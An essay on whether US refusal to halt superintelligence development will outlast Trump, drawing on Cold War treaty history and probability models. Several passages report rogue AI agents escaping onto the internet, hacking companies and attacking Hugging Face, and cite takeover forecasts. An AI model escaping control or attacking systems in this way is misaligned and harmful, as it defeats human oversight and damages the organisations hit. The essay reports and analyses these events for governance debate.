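In 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe in response to new Soviet ones while negotiating with Moscow. Reagan inherited this plan, and in November 1981 he offered to cancel the deployment if Moscow scrapped its own missiles, an offer known as the zero option. The Soviets refused, and walked out of the talks in late 1983 when the first American missiles arrived.

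The talks resumed in 1985, and Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. According to *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles within three years. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846.

Moscow shifted its position more than Washington did. Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, doubted that the Soviet economy could support such a large military. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty 1987 2019* (2019) includes a declassified memo from February 1987 in which his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to stop tying the missile deal to limits on American missile defence. Yakovlev argued that a scandal had weakened Reagan and that little time remained before Reagan left office. Gorbachev took the advice. He also surprised the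 Americans by accepting very intrusive inspections, which had looked like an insurmountable obstacle. The treaty suggests that objections to inspections can fade once both leaders want a deal, even if Chinese inspectors in American data centres may seem just as unrealistic today.

Writers disagree about why the Soviets changed their position. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan’s Zero Option* credits the American deployments, after which "the Soviets folded". Bohlen and colleagues agree that the deployments mattered, but say Gorbachev was also very important and note that Reagan became more interested in arms reductions in his second term. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, emphasises the campaign for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Reagan fought that campaign and claimed in 1982 that "Soviet agents" had instigated it, but according to Wittner his administration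 still adapted its policy to the public mood. Trump's talk of a "sick conspiracy" to help China is very similar to Reagan's claim, so it does not rule out a later change in his AI policy.

If the deployments were decisive, the case is less helpful to supporters of a halt. A government can build a missile, use it as leverage in negotiations and then destroy it. Alignment pessimists think nobody could safely do this with a superintelligence, so Washington would need other leverage, such as access to chips.

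In October 2018, Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, citing Russian violations and China's freedom to build missiles that the treaty banned. The treaty ended in August 2019. An AI halt might have to last for decades, through several presidents who would each have the same power to withdraw.

### Nixon and biological weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons since 1943 and had a stockpile when Nixon took office in January 1969. His government began a review that spring. On 25 November he renounced the weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He also ordered the disposal of the stocks and limited research to defence.

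Public anger about chemical weapons had made it easier for Nixon to give up germ weapons, especially after thousands of sheep died near an Army nerve-gas test in Utah in 1968. The reviewers also thought germ weapons were unreliable and added little to a nuclear arsenal. Nixon kept the weapons he found more useful, retaining chemical weapons for retaliation and exempting tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam.

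Nixon therefore gave up something he could easily spare. Trump sees AI as a main source of American power, so a halt would be a much greater sacrifice.

In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning biological weapons. The convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. The United States could survive this deception because it could deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A secret project to build superintelligence could be far more dangerous, which is why the MIRI draft relies heavily on inspectors.

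### Reagan and the ozone layer

In May 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. They blamed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Formal treaty talks began in December 1986, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

Reagan's cabinet was divided over how far to cut CFC use. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies questioned the science and opposed deep cuts, while Secretary of State George Shultz and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to halve it. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) includes the economic study that helped settle the argument. The president's economic advisers, who had been sceptical of regulation, calculated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits around 100 times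 the costs. A further 30% cut also looked worthwhile.

On 18 June 1987 Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he approved every position Shultz's State Department supported. His two operations for skin cancer may have influenced him.

The threat of domestic regulation also helped. The State Department warned that if the talks failed, courts would probably force the EPA to restrict CFCs in the United States alone, putting American companies at a disadvantage. A treaty would bind their competitors too. If AI companies faced a strict domestic limit, they might support an international one for the same reason, but no federal law currently requires an agency to limit AI.

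Reagan's 1987 decisions on the ozone treaty were barely a reversal. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and its negotiators were already pressing for a strong treaty. The White House's *Stratospheric Ozone Decision Memorandum* (1987) described the decisions as allowing them to "reaffirm strong measures". Reagan had refused to let the deregulators in his administration overturn an existing policy, whereas supporters of an AI halt have no such policy to defend.

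Industry also had less to lose. Reagan's EPA chief, Lee Thomas, told TIME that the president was especially supportive once it was clear that business backed the treaty and that alternatives to CFCs had a market. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) contrasts the CFC market, about $10 billion, with NVIDIA's value of $4 trillion. This exaggerates the difference because it compares the size of a market with a company's stock market value. But the AI industry is still far larger, and it has no safe substitute for more capable models.

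### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority to control dangerous uses of atomic energy. Under the plan, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would eventually give them up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace how this radical idea became official policy. The bomb had shocked the public, the war had discredited ordinary diplomacy, and scientists campaigned for international control. Secretary of State James Byrnes had favoured a harder line but changed his mind in late 1945, when the bomb did not help him in negotiations with the Soviets.

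The plan failed largely over who would go first. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources at the start, with the United States giving up its bombs only later. The Soviet counterproposal would have required the destruction of all atomic weapons within three months. Baruch also wanted to remove the Soviet veto over punishments. In December 1946 ten countries voted for his plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it.

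Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. US-Soviet relations were getting worse, both countries kept working on bombs during the talks, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The forum post *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* instead says the chance for an agreement ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, politics had already ended that chance three years before the Soviet test.

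The Baruch Plan's failure shows that a willing American president is not enough to secure an international agreement. The MIRI draft partly avoids the question of who goes first by giving the United States and China the same deadline for declaring their chips. However, AI has not yet caused a disaster like Hiroshima that would frighten both governments into negotiating.

### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

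The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 made some American scientists and politicians want a much bigger weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "Super", which was still only a theory. At the end of October the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met to consider it. They thought an energetic programme had a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight present opposed an all-out effort. Six wanted an unconditional promise not to build the weapon. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same promise.

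In November the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, reported to Truman in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* that three of the five commissioners opposed going ahead. The other two wanted to approach Moscow secretly first and build the bomb if that failed. One of them, Gordon Dean, argued that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly". Henry Smyth, who opposed going ahead, pointed out that a decision to wait was easier to reverse than a decision to proceed.

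Truman decided to proceed with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. His letter to Lilienthal, in the *Papers of Harry S Truman*, ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible. Despite the cautious wording, this meant building one, because the advisers had already warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked. AI developers face a similar problem with models they have not yet trained.

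The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. The physicist Herbert York argues in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the United States could safely have held back. In his view, without the American test to spur them on and its fallout to analyse, the Soviets would probably not have tested such a design until 1957 or 1958. Even if they had still tested it in 1955, the United States could have caught up within months, and its large stock of atomic bombs would have deterred them in the meantime.

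York had the benefit of hindsight, and Truman did not know how far the Soviets had got. The argument also depends on that stock of atomic bombs. A country that gave up superintelligence might have no adequate defence if a rival built it and could control it.

Fermi and Rabi expected to detect a rival's test from a distance, so they thought a promise might work without inspectors. A large training run produces no explosion or fallout, so a halt would need inspectors from the start.

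The Soviet atomic test of 1949 shocked Truman's government into racing harder. Whether a shock could lead to a halt in AI, as people who see current US policy as temporary hope, depends largely on the kind of shock. An accident at an American developer might make a president more cautious, while a surprise Chinese breakthrough would probably make a president less so.

### What the five cases have in common

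| Case | Starting policy | Main change | Time from that change | Did the technology exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile treaty | Build-up, with an offer to scrap missiles on both sides | New Soviet leader | 33 months to signature | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Offensive programme | New American president | 10 months to renunciation; 39 to the convention | Yes |
| Ozone treaty | Deregulation, but some limits on CFCs | Discovery of the ozone hole | 28 months to signature | Yes |
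| Baruch Plan | American monopoly of the bomb | None large enough to overcome distrust | No treaty | Yes |
| Hydrogen bomb | Low-priority research | Soviet atomic test | 5 months to the decision to proceed | No |

Two of the three reversals came in 1987, when Reagan had been president for more than six years, his party had lost the Senate and scandal was weakening him. This is some encouragement for anyone who hopes Trump will change his mind, and Trump will also face a Democratic Congress from January. But no president in this sample abandoned a position he had firmly defended in public, and Trump has publicly refused even a slowdown. Reagan had already proposed scrapping the missiles in 1981 and had taken no firm stand on CFCs, while Nixon ended a programme he had inherited.

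Only the missile treaty depended on the other side changing leaders. Nixon acted alone, and Reagan chose his position on CFCs while Japan, the Soviet Union and the European Commission were still resisting deep cuts. But the ozone treaty needed other governments to agree, as a full halt would.

All three reversals limited something that already existed. Officials could count the missiles, judge the germ weapons' military value and estimate the deaths from CFCs. A halt would be meant to prevent a system that nobody has built and whose benefits and dangers are disputed. The hydrogen bomb was the one case of that kind, and the government went ahead with it.

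The odds of a reversal cannot be estimated from five hand-picked cases. Famous treaties are easy to find, but many governments that kept competing never made a single decision that historians could study. A different selection could easily change the counts.

### How long a reversal takes

The three successful cases took between 28 and 39 months to go from the main change to a signed international agreement. If an equally important change happened in early December 2026, the same pace would produce an agreement on AI between April 2029 and March 2030. A full halt in the near term would therefore have to be arranged faster than any of these agreements was.

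This estimate is rough because it depends on the starting point. The missile treaty took six years if measured from the first talks in 1981. A crisis can also speed up an agreement. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been discussing a nuclear test ban since 1958, and they signed one covering most tests less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

Reagan settled his position on CFCs within a week of meeting his cabinet. A president who became frightened of AI could therefore act domestically within days, but an agreement with China would probably take years.

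### Trump and TikTok

Trump reversed his position on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. In August 2020 he called it a threat to national security and ordered a ban unless its owner sold the American business, but courts blocked the ban. By March 2024 he opposed a ban, arguing that it would help Facebook.

Congress passed its own law the next month, requiring that TikTok be sold or banned, and the Supreme Court upheld it on 17 January 2025. Three days later Trump returned to office and told the Justice Department not to enforce it. He extended the delay several times until January 2026, when a group of mostly American investors completed a deal to take control of TikTok's American business.

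Trump's reversal on TikTok took about three and a half years, most of which he spent out of office. Like his changes on chip exports, it shows that he will drop a national security argument when he sees something to gain. Here he gained a popular app, which he credited with helping him win young voters, and a deal he could celebrate.

Trump moved from restricting TikTok towards permitting it, which pleased users and investors. An AI halt would require him to move towards restriction and accept a fall in share prices. An agreement with Xi that he could present as a historic triumph might tempt him, but he would have to impose limits on American companies to get it.

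## What pessimists conclude, and how far the evidence should move them

Alignment pessimists have drawn different conclusions from US policy in 2025 and 2026. Many still campaign for a halt. Others now try to influence the AI companies or the state of California, because they think superintelligence could arrive before the next president takes office. A few expect no halt from anyone.

### Campaigning against the odds

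Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, so governments must stop anyone from making one. On the book's first anniversary, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounted how OpenAI's agents had got out onto the internet and then hacked other companies. It also noted that the book's admirers ranged from Steve Bannon to the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, and that Congressman Brad Sherman had held up a copy in Congress.

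Soares, MIRI's president, thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). That he and Yudkowsky still campaign for a halt is poor evidence that they expect to succeed, because someone who thinks the alternative is extinction would work for a halt as readily with a 5% chance of success as with a 50% chance.

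*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* calls for a law against making general AI more capable. Its author, whose organisation has its own draft treaty, would set the limit conservatively because nobody knows how much further developers can go before something goes badly wrong. The author concedes that many people now worried about AI came to the subject late and have not grasped every reason for concern, but argues that what they have already agreed with in public is enough to justify action. That argument underrates how much people who agree about the danger can disagree about the remedy. Amodei, for example, accepts that AI could be catastrophic but rejects a halt.

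Another campaigner, Andrea Miotti, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. He may be right that waiting is dangerous, but campaigners don't control when governments act. The summer's cyberattacks were a warning shot of sorts, and they led to a voluntary accord.

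*Today might be my last birthday* describes why its pessimistic writer used to ignore governments, which seemed too irrational to stop a race to superintelligence. The writer now thinks some officials will listen to scientists, because hundreds of scientists have signed a statement on extinction risk, prominent people have endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and Geoffrey Hinton, who warns about AI, has won a Nobel Prize. But the statement, from 2023, and Hinton's prize, from 2024, both came before the present administration took office, and it has still refused to slow down. Campaigners can get a hearing more easily than they could a few years ago, but they are still far from changing policy.

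### Building the off switch first

MIRI's governance team considers four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. The United States could run a national project to build superintelligence first. Governments could leave most decisions to the companies, which is roughly how MIRI described the situation in April 2026. Countries could hold each other back by sabotaging dangerous projects or threatening to. Or they could build an off switch for AI development and then probably use it.

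MIRI rejects the national project because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so the winner of the race would soon lose power to its own machines. Leaving decisions to companies does nothing about that problem. Sabotage might keep AI weak for a time, but each country would have to spot a dangerous project early enough to stop it, and the attacks could start a war.

MIRI wants governments to start building the off switch before they agree that a halt is necessary. Someone who worries about terrorists using AI, but not about extinction, might still want the government to be able to shut a project down. If a disaster then frightened people, the United States could pause quickly and use its own pause as leverage for a global one. MIRI thinks an international pause would be safer and politically easier than a US pause alone. It also warns that the fatal disaster may come before any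 smaller one large enough to prompt a pause.

This plan's weak point is that an off switch also needs political will, though less than a halt does. The Trump administration has ended the reporting requirements from which inspectors would have learned where to look. MIRI also concedes that building the infrastructure could take years, so a government that started in January 2027 might finish too late if the shortest forecasts of superintelligence are right.

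Some people who distrust governments make a different objection, that officials could abuse the power to stop AI, for example by deciding which companies may continue. MIRI answers that this danger is greatest if one country has already won the race and imposes the rules alone, and that an off switch many countries build together would be harder for any one of them to misuse. This is plausible, but in the MIRI draft two countries would build most of it.

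### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause before reaching a deal with China. One of its researchers, Eli Lifland (2026), recommends in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that AI research and development pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that Washington is serious. He says the United States should then try very hard to negotiate. The result could be the project's Plan A, the slow path to superintelligence described in *AI 2040*, or something like the MIRI draft, which the project calls Plan S. If China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing and try to slow China down, a fallback the project calls Plan B.

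Lifland was answering Amodei's November essay, and the two disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. Amodei appears to think that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks getting the risk that low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so China would have to slow down as well.

On his figures, the delays companies have offered so far are tiny by comparison. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much better model is allowed to help build its successors. According to the AI Futures Project's model, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a waiting period of 14 days. Keeping this up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the first milestone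 by about two weeks and the second by about four. Delaying one large training run by six weeks would gain two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These are medians with wide uncertainty, but they would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for such measures to gain years.

A government that pauses first has less to offer in return for the other side stopping. Reagan, by contrast, kept deploying missiles while he negotiated their removal. Lifland's fallback reduces this disadvantage because the United States would resume if the talks failed, but a president would have to be willing to look weak for some months.

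The AI Futures Project does not predict that governments will adopt Plan A. It published the scenario in July 2026 and called it "plausible enough to aim for", which could describe a 10% chance or a 40% chance. The project dates the deal to 2029 because a scenario needs dates, though it would like governments to act sooner. It says the deal in the scenario comes "only in the nick of time", and that without it superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

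That leaves the next president very little time. The successful past agreements took 28 to 39 months from the change that made them possible, so one that began with the inauguration in January 2029 would be ready between May 2031 and April 2032. A president from either party would also face political obstacles to signing it. Some readers of Plan A compare it to Nixon's opening to China, which a president with weaker anti-communist credentials could hardly have attempted. A Democrat who proposed a deal with Beijing would be accused of weakness from the start, while the leading Republicans would have to abandon their own policy.

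### What to do if Washington refuses

Pessimists who expect little from Washington still have to decide what the AI companies should do. Scott Alexander, a blogger many of them read, has been central to this dispute since the autumn. His first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments. His second, which he explains in a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously.

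Alexander complains that opponents of a mutual pause keep arguing against a unilateral one, which he does not want. Some opponents argue, more persuasively, that China might sign, spend the pause building chip factories, and then break the agreement once the American lead was gone. A pause on training alone would allow this. The MIRI draft partly answers the objection because it also covers new chips and chip research.

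If both kinds of pause fail, Alexander wants to keep open a third option, Plan C. The more careful companies would build dangerous AI as far ahead of the others as they could, work on making it safe, and release it only when less careful rivals were about to catch up. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is functionally the same as the nationalist argument for racing. In both cases, he writes, people who believe they are the good side conclude that they should build the dangerous technology first.

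The resemblance doesn't prove Alexander wrong, since one side may really be more careful. A more practical weakness of Plan C is that the lead may be too short to use. The AI Futures Project expects the winner of the race to have only a small lead, and doesn't expect the winner to slow down voluntarily.

Alexander was arguing against "SURA" ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), a strategy in which employees or companies stop work on frontier AI and tell the world why. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He also thinks the two sides differ less in practice than they seem to, since Alexander still supports a global pause.

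Irving (2026), another critic, suggests in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company could stop its training runs, move the staff to alignment and existing products, and start again if nobody followed. The company would give up much less than by quitting, and Irving thinks Alexander's conclusions don't hold for this kind of pause. Irving doubts that a company would agree more readily to pause only if others do, because it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, and companies seldom do that.

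A company could try Irving's plan without Trump's permission or an antitrust waiver. But the company would be stopping voluntarily and could restart the next day, so this would not be a halt. It would help supporters of a halt mainly by making the danger harder for a president to dismiss as a marketing trick, since a leading developer would have given up revenue out of fear of its own models.

Some pessimists think no signal will work because the government and the leading companies form a single bloc that is ahead of everyone else, wants to stay there, and will not sign a treaty whatever other countries do. They are right about the present administration, but the government and the companies are unlikely to be a single bloc, given the forced withdrawal in June and the quarrel over a slowdown in September. A president with different beliefs would face a divided industry and have the support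 of some of its leaders.

In *Against Desperation*, Seru (2026) does not expect pausing or pacing "to any meaningful extent" and does not try to persuade readers of this view. She mainly argues that, if nobody is going to stop, people should try to get on with AI systems that may not share their aims, and treat them less as enemies. Most alignment pessimists would reply that a superintelligence that did not already care about people would have no reason to treat them well.

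### How little time some pessimists expect

Pessimists attach dates and percentages to their forecasts of AI more readily than to forecasts of a halt. Seru's expectation of no meaningful pause and the AI Futures Project's "plausible enough to aim for" are both judgements in words. Recent forecasts of AI are more exact, and several are alarming:

| Forecaster | What is forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
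| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Companies build AI that is smarter than humans | Probably within 1 to 10 years |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 30 September 2026 | Companies automate AI research | About 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Nikola Jurkovic, 13 November 2026 | Superintelligence, if nobody slows down | Median perhaps early 2028 |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI systems could take over | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
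| Zvi Mowshowitz, 18 November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

Kokotajlo gave his figure at Hawley's Senate hearing on rogue agents. He also testified that about a thousand agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that companies with automated research would have swarms hundreds of times larger (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, also wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

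The November forecasts are not independent, because most of them respond to one report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on how far AI has sped up research inside Anthropic. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, cites a calculation that the present speed-up matches what *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, projected for around March 2027. Mowshowitz takes the report seriously but thinks some people are overreacting, and that they could have learned most of it months earlier from what the companies were saying.

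If superintelligence is likely in early 2028, any plan that depends on the next president will come too late. Jurkovic concludes that, in many of the cases where alignment fails, only a pause or a very sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months would prevent catastrophe. He thinks most non-technical people working on AI safety are pursuing plans that will take effect too late. He thinks they should instead press the companies to stop without government involvement, or press California to pass a law or issue an order. He would lobby Congress or Trump only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

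California cannot bind Texas, let alone China, so a state order would gain some months at best. Jurkovic's advice is also risky if he is wrong about the dates. If everyone followed it and superintelligence took until 2033, nobody would have spent the intervening years preparing federal inspectors, a register of chips or a treaty. Mowshowitz sensibly says that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than there may be, or if it works only if the crucial events come in 2027.

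### How much one event should change a pessimist's mind

Pessimists who expect more time than Jurkovic does need to know whether American refusal will outlast Trump. They can use a likelihood ratio to check how much an event bears on that question. The ratio is the probability of the event if refusal will outlast him, divided by its probability if refusal won't. An event that was equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind, however dramatic or important it was.

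The updated odds are the original odds multiplied by the ratio. For someone who thinks the temporary and closed-window readings equally likely, the original odds are 1 to 1. If an event is twice as probable on the temporary reading as on the closed-window reading, the odds become 2 to 1, which gives the temporary reading a probability of 67%.

The probabilities below are illustrative guesses for four prominent events. A ratio above 1 favours the temporary reading.

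| Event | Probability if refusal is temporary | Probability if the window has closed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | 95% | 95% | 1.0 |
| Senate removes the moratorium on state laws, July 2025 | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| Two models withdrawn, then a quick settlement, June 2026 | 8% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Trump refuses a slowdown, September 2026 | 80% | 95% | 0.84 |

The Action Plan gives a pessimist almost no evidence about which reading is right. Trump had campaigned against Biden's AI policy and in his first week ordered a plan for American dominance, so either reading would have led a pessimist to expect a document much like the one he published.

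The Senate vote slightly favours the temporary reading. If money and rivalry with China controlled Congress regardless of what the president did, the moratorium should have had a better chance of surviving. But many senators had other reasons to remove it, and they would have had those reasons on either reading, so the lopsided margin adds very little evidence.

Few people would have predicted the June withdrawal, but it isn't strong evidence for either reading, because an accelerationist government was about equally unlikely to restrict a leading American product under both. The settlement fits the closed-window reading a little better, but the shock was too small for that to count for much.

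Trump's refusal of the executives in September was likely on both readings. It was less likely on the temporary reading, which holds that the refusal depends on his coalition, because part of that coalition had just changed its mind. Trump also believes the danger is a hoax, and his successor may not share that belief. Taking that into account might bring this ratio back to about 1.

The four ratios multiply to 0.81, so a pessimist who started at 50% should now give the temporary reading about 45%. Even that change may be too large, because multiplying the ratios assumes that the events were independent of one another on either reading. The June and September events both reflect one president's attitudes, so counting them separately partly counts those attitudes twice.

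Most events since January 2025 involve Trump, and the two readings differ only in what they predict about people who owe him nothing. If the leading Democratic contenders for 2028 had all rejected a halt, that might have been 15% likely on the temporary reading and 50% likely on the closed-window reading, a ratio of 0.3. Most of them instead avoided the question. If that was 65% likely on the temporary reading and 50% likely on the closed-window reading, the ratio is 1.3, which brings the pessimist back to about 51%.

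### The yearly chance of a halt

A simple model shows when the choice between the readings matters. Suppose that on both readings the chance that the United States begins a halt is 2% in both 2027 and 2028, since the same president is in office. From 2029, the annual chance stays at 2% if the window has closed but rises to 8% if the refusal was temporary. These numbers are also guesses, and the model assumes that superintelligence has not arrived first.

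Both readings give about a 4% chance of a halt by the end of 2028, since the chance of no halt in two years is 0.98 × 0.98, or 96%. By the end of 2032, the chance of a halt is 11% on the closed-window reading (1 − 0.98⁶) and 31% on the temporary reading (1 − 0.98² × 0.92⁴).

| Halt begins by the end of | If the window has closed | If refusal is temporary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
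| 2028 | 4% | 4% | 0 points |
| 2029 | 6% | 12% | 6 points |
| 2030 | 8% | 19% | 11 points |
| 2031 | 10% | 25% | 16 points |
| 2032 | 11% | 31% | 20 points |

Someone who is sure that superintelligence will arrive before 2029 can stop reading at the second row, where the two readings give the same answer. Whether American refusal will outlast Trump has almost no practical importance for that person, but it matters a lot to someone who expects superintelligence in the early 2030s.

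Most people are unsure when superintelligence will arrive. Suppose a pessimist gives a 50% chance that it arrives at the end of 2028, in line with Kokotajlo's figure for automated research, and a 50% chance that it arrives after 2032. The chance of a halt in time is then about 8% if the window has closed and 18% if it has not. The difference has halved, but the temporary reading still more than doubles the chance.

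Under this model, the four events in the earlier table should change anyone's plans very little. A pessimist who gives each reading 50% has a 21% chance of a halt by the end of 2032. Lowering the temporary reading to 45% reduces that chance to 20%. A gloomier pessimist might ignore the Senate vote and give the June settlement and the September refusal likelihood ratios of 0.5 each. That would lower the temporary reading to 20%, but the chance of a halt would still be 15%. Even the 11% chance that remains if the window is closed might be worth working for if every other way of avoiding catastrophe looked worse.

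### Changing the assumptions

The figure of 8% a year matters more than any of these updates, and it combines uncertainty about whether the next president will take the danger seriously with uncertainty about whether that president will start a halt. If, on the temporary reading, there is a 40% chance that the next president takes the danger seriously, and such a president has a 17% chance each year of starting a halt while any other has 2%, the average is 8%. But the same person would be president for all four years, so a president who was unwilling in 2029 would probably still be unwilling in 2032. Allowing for this lowers the chance of a halt by the end of 2032 slightly, from 31% to 29%.

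A full halt would also need China's agreement, and past agreements took more than two years to negotiate. If the yearly chance of an international halt rises to 8% only in 2031, the chance of one by the end of 2032 is 22% on the temporary reading and 11% if the window is closed. The two readings then give the same chance for two years longer, through 2030, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2030 is in nearly the same position as someone who expects it in 2028.

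A severe accident could bring the difference between the readings forward. Take an incident as bad as the one Jurkovic is waiting for, and suppose there is a 15% chance of one each year. On the temporary reading it leads to a halt 30% of the time. On the closed-window reading the government mostly responds with tighter security, and a halt follows only 3% of the time. Adding this to the original yearly chances gives:

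| Halt begins by the end of | Window closed, with shocks | Refusal temporary, with shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2% | 6% |
| 2028 | 5% | 12% |
| 2030 | 9% | 32% |
| 2032 | 14% | 48% |

The readings now differ before Trump leaves office, so the argument matters even to someone who expects superintelligence in 2028. That person needs to know whether this president would change course after a disaster, and the record offers little evidence on that. The Hugging Face attack and the other incidents of the summer led to an accord and a task force but no limit on development, so 30% may be too high. If such a disaster had only a 10% chance of leading to a halt on the temporary reading, the chance of a halt by the end of 2028 would be 7%, compared with 5% if the window had closed.
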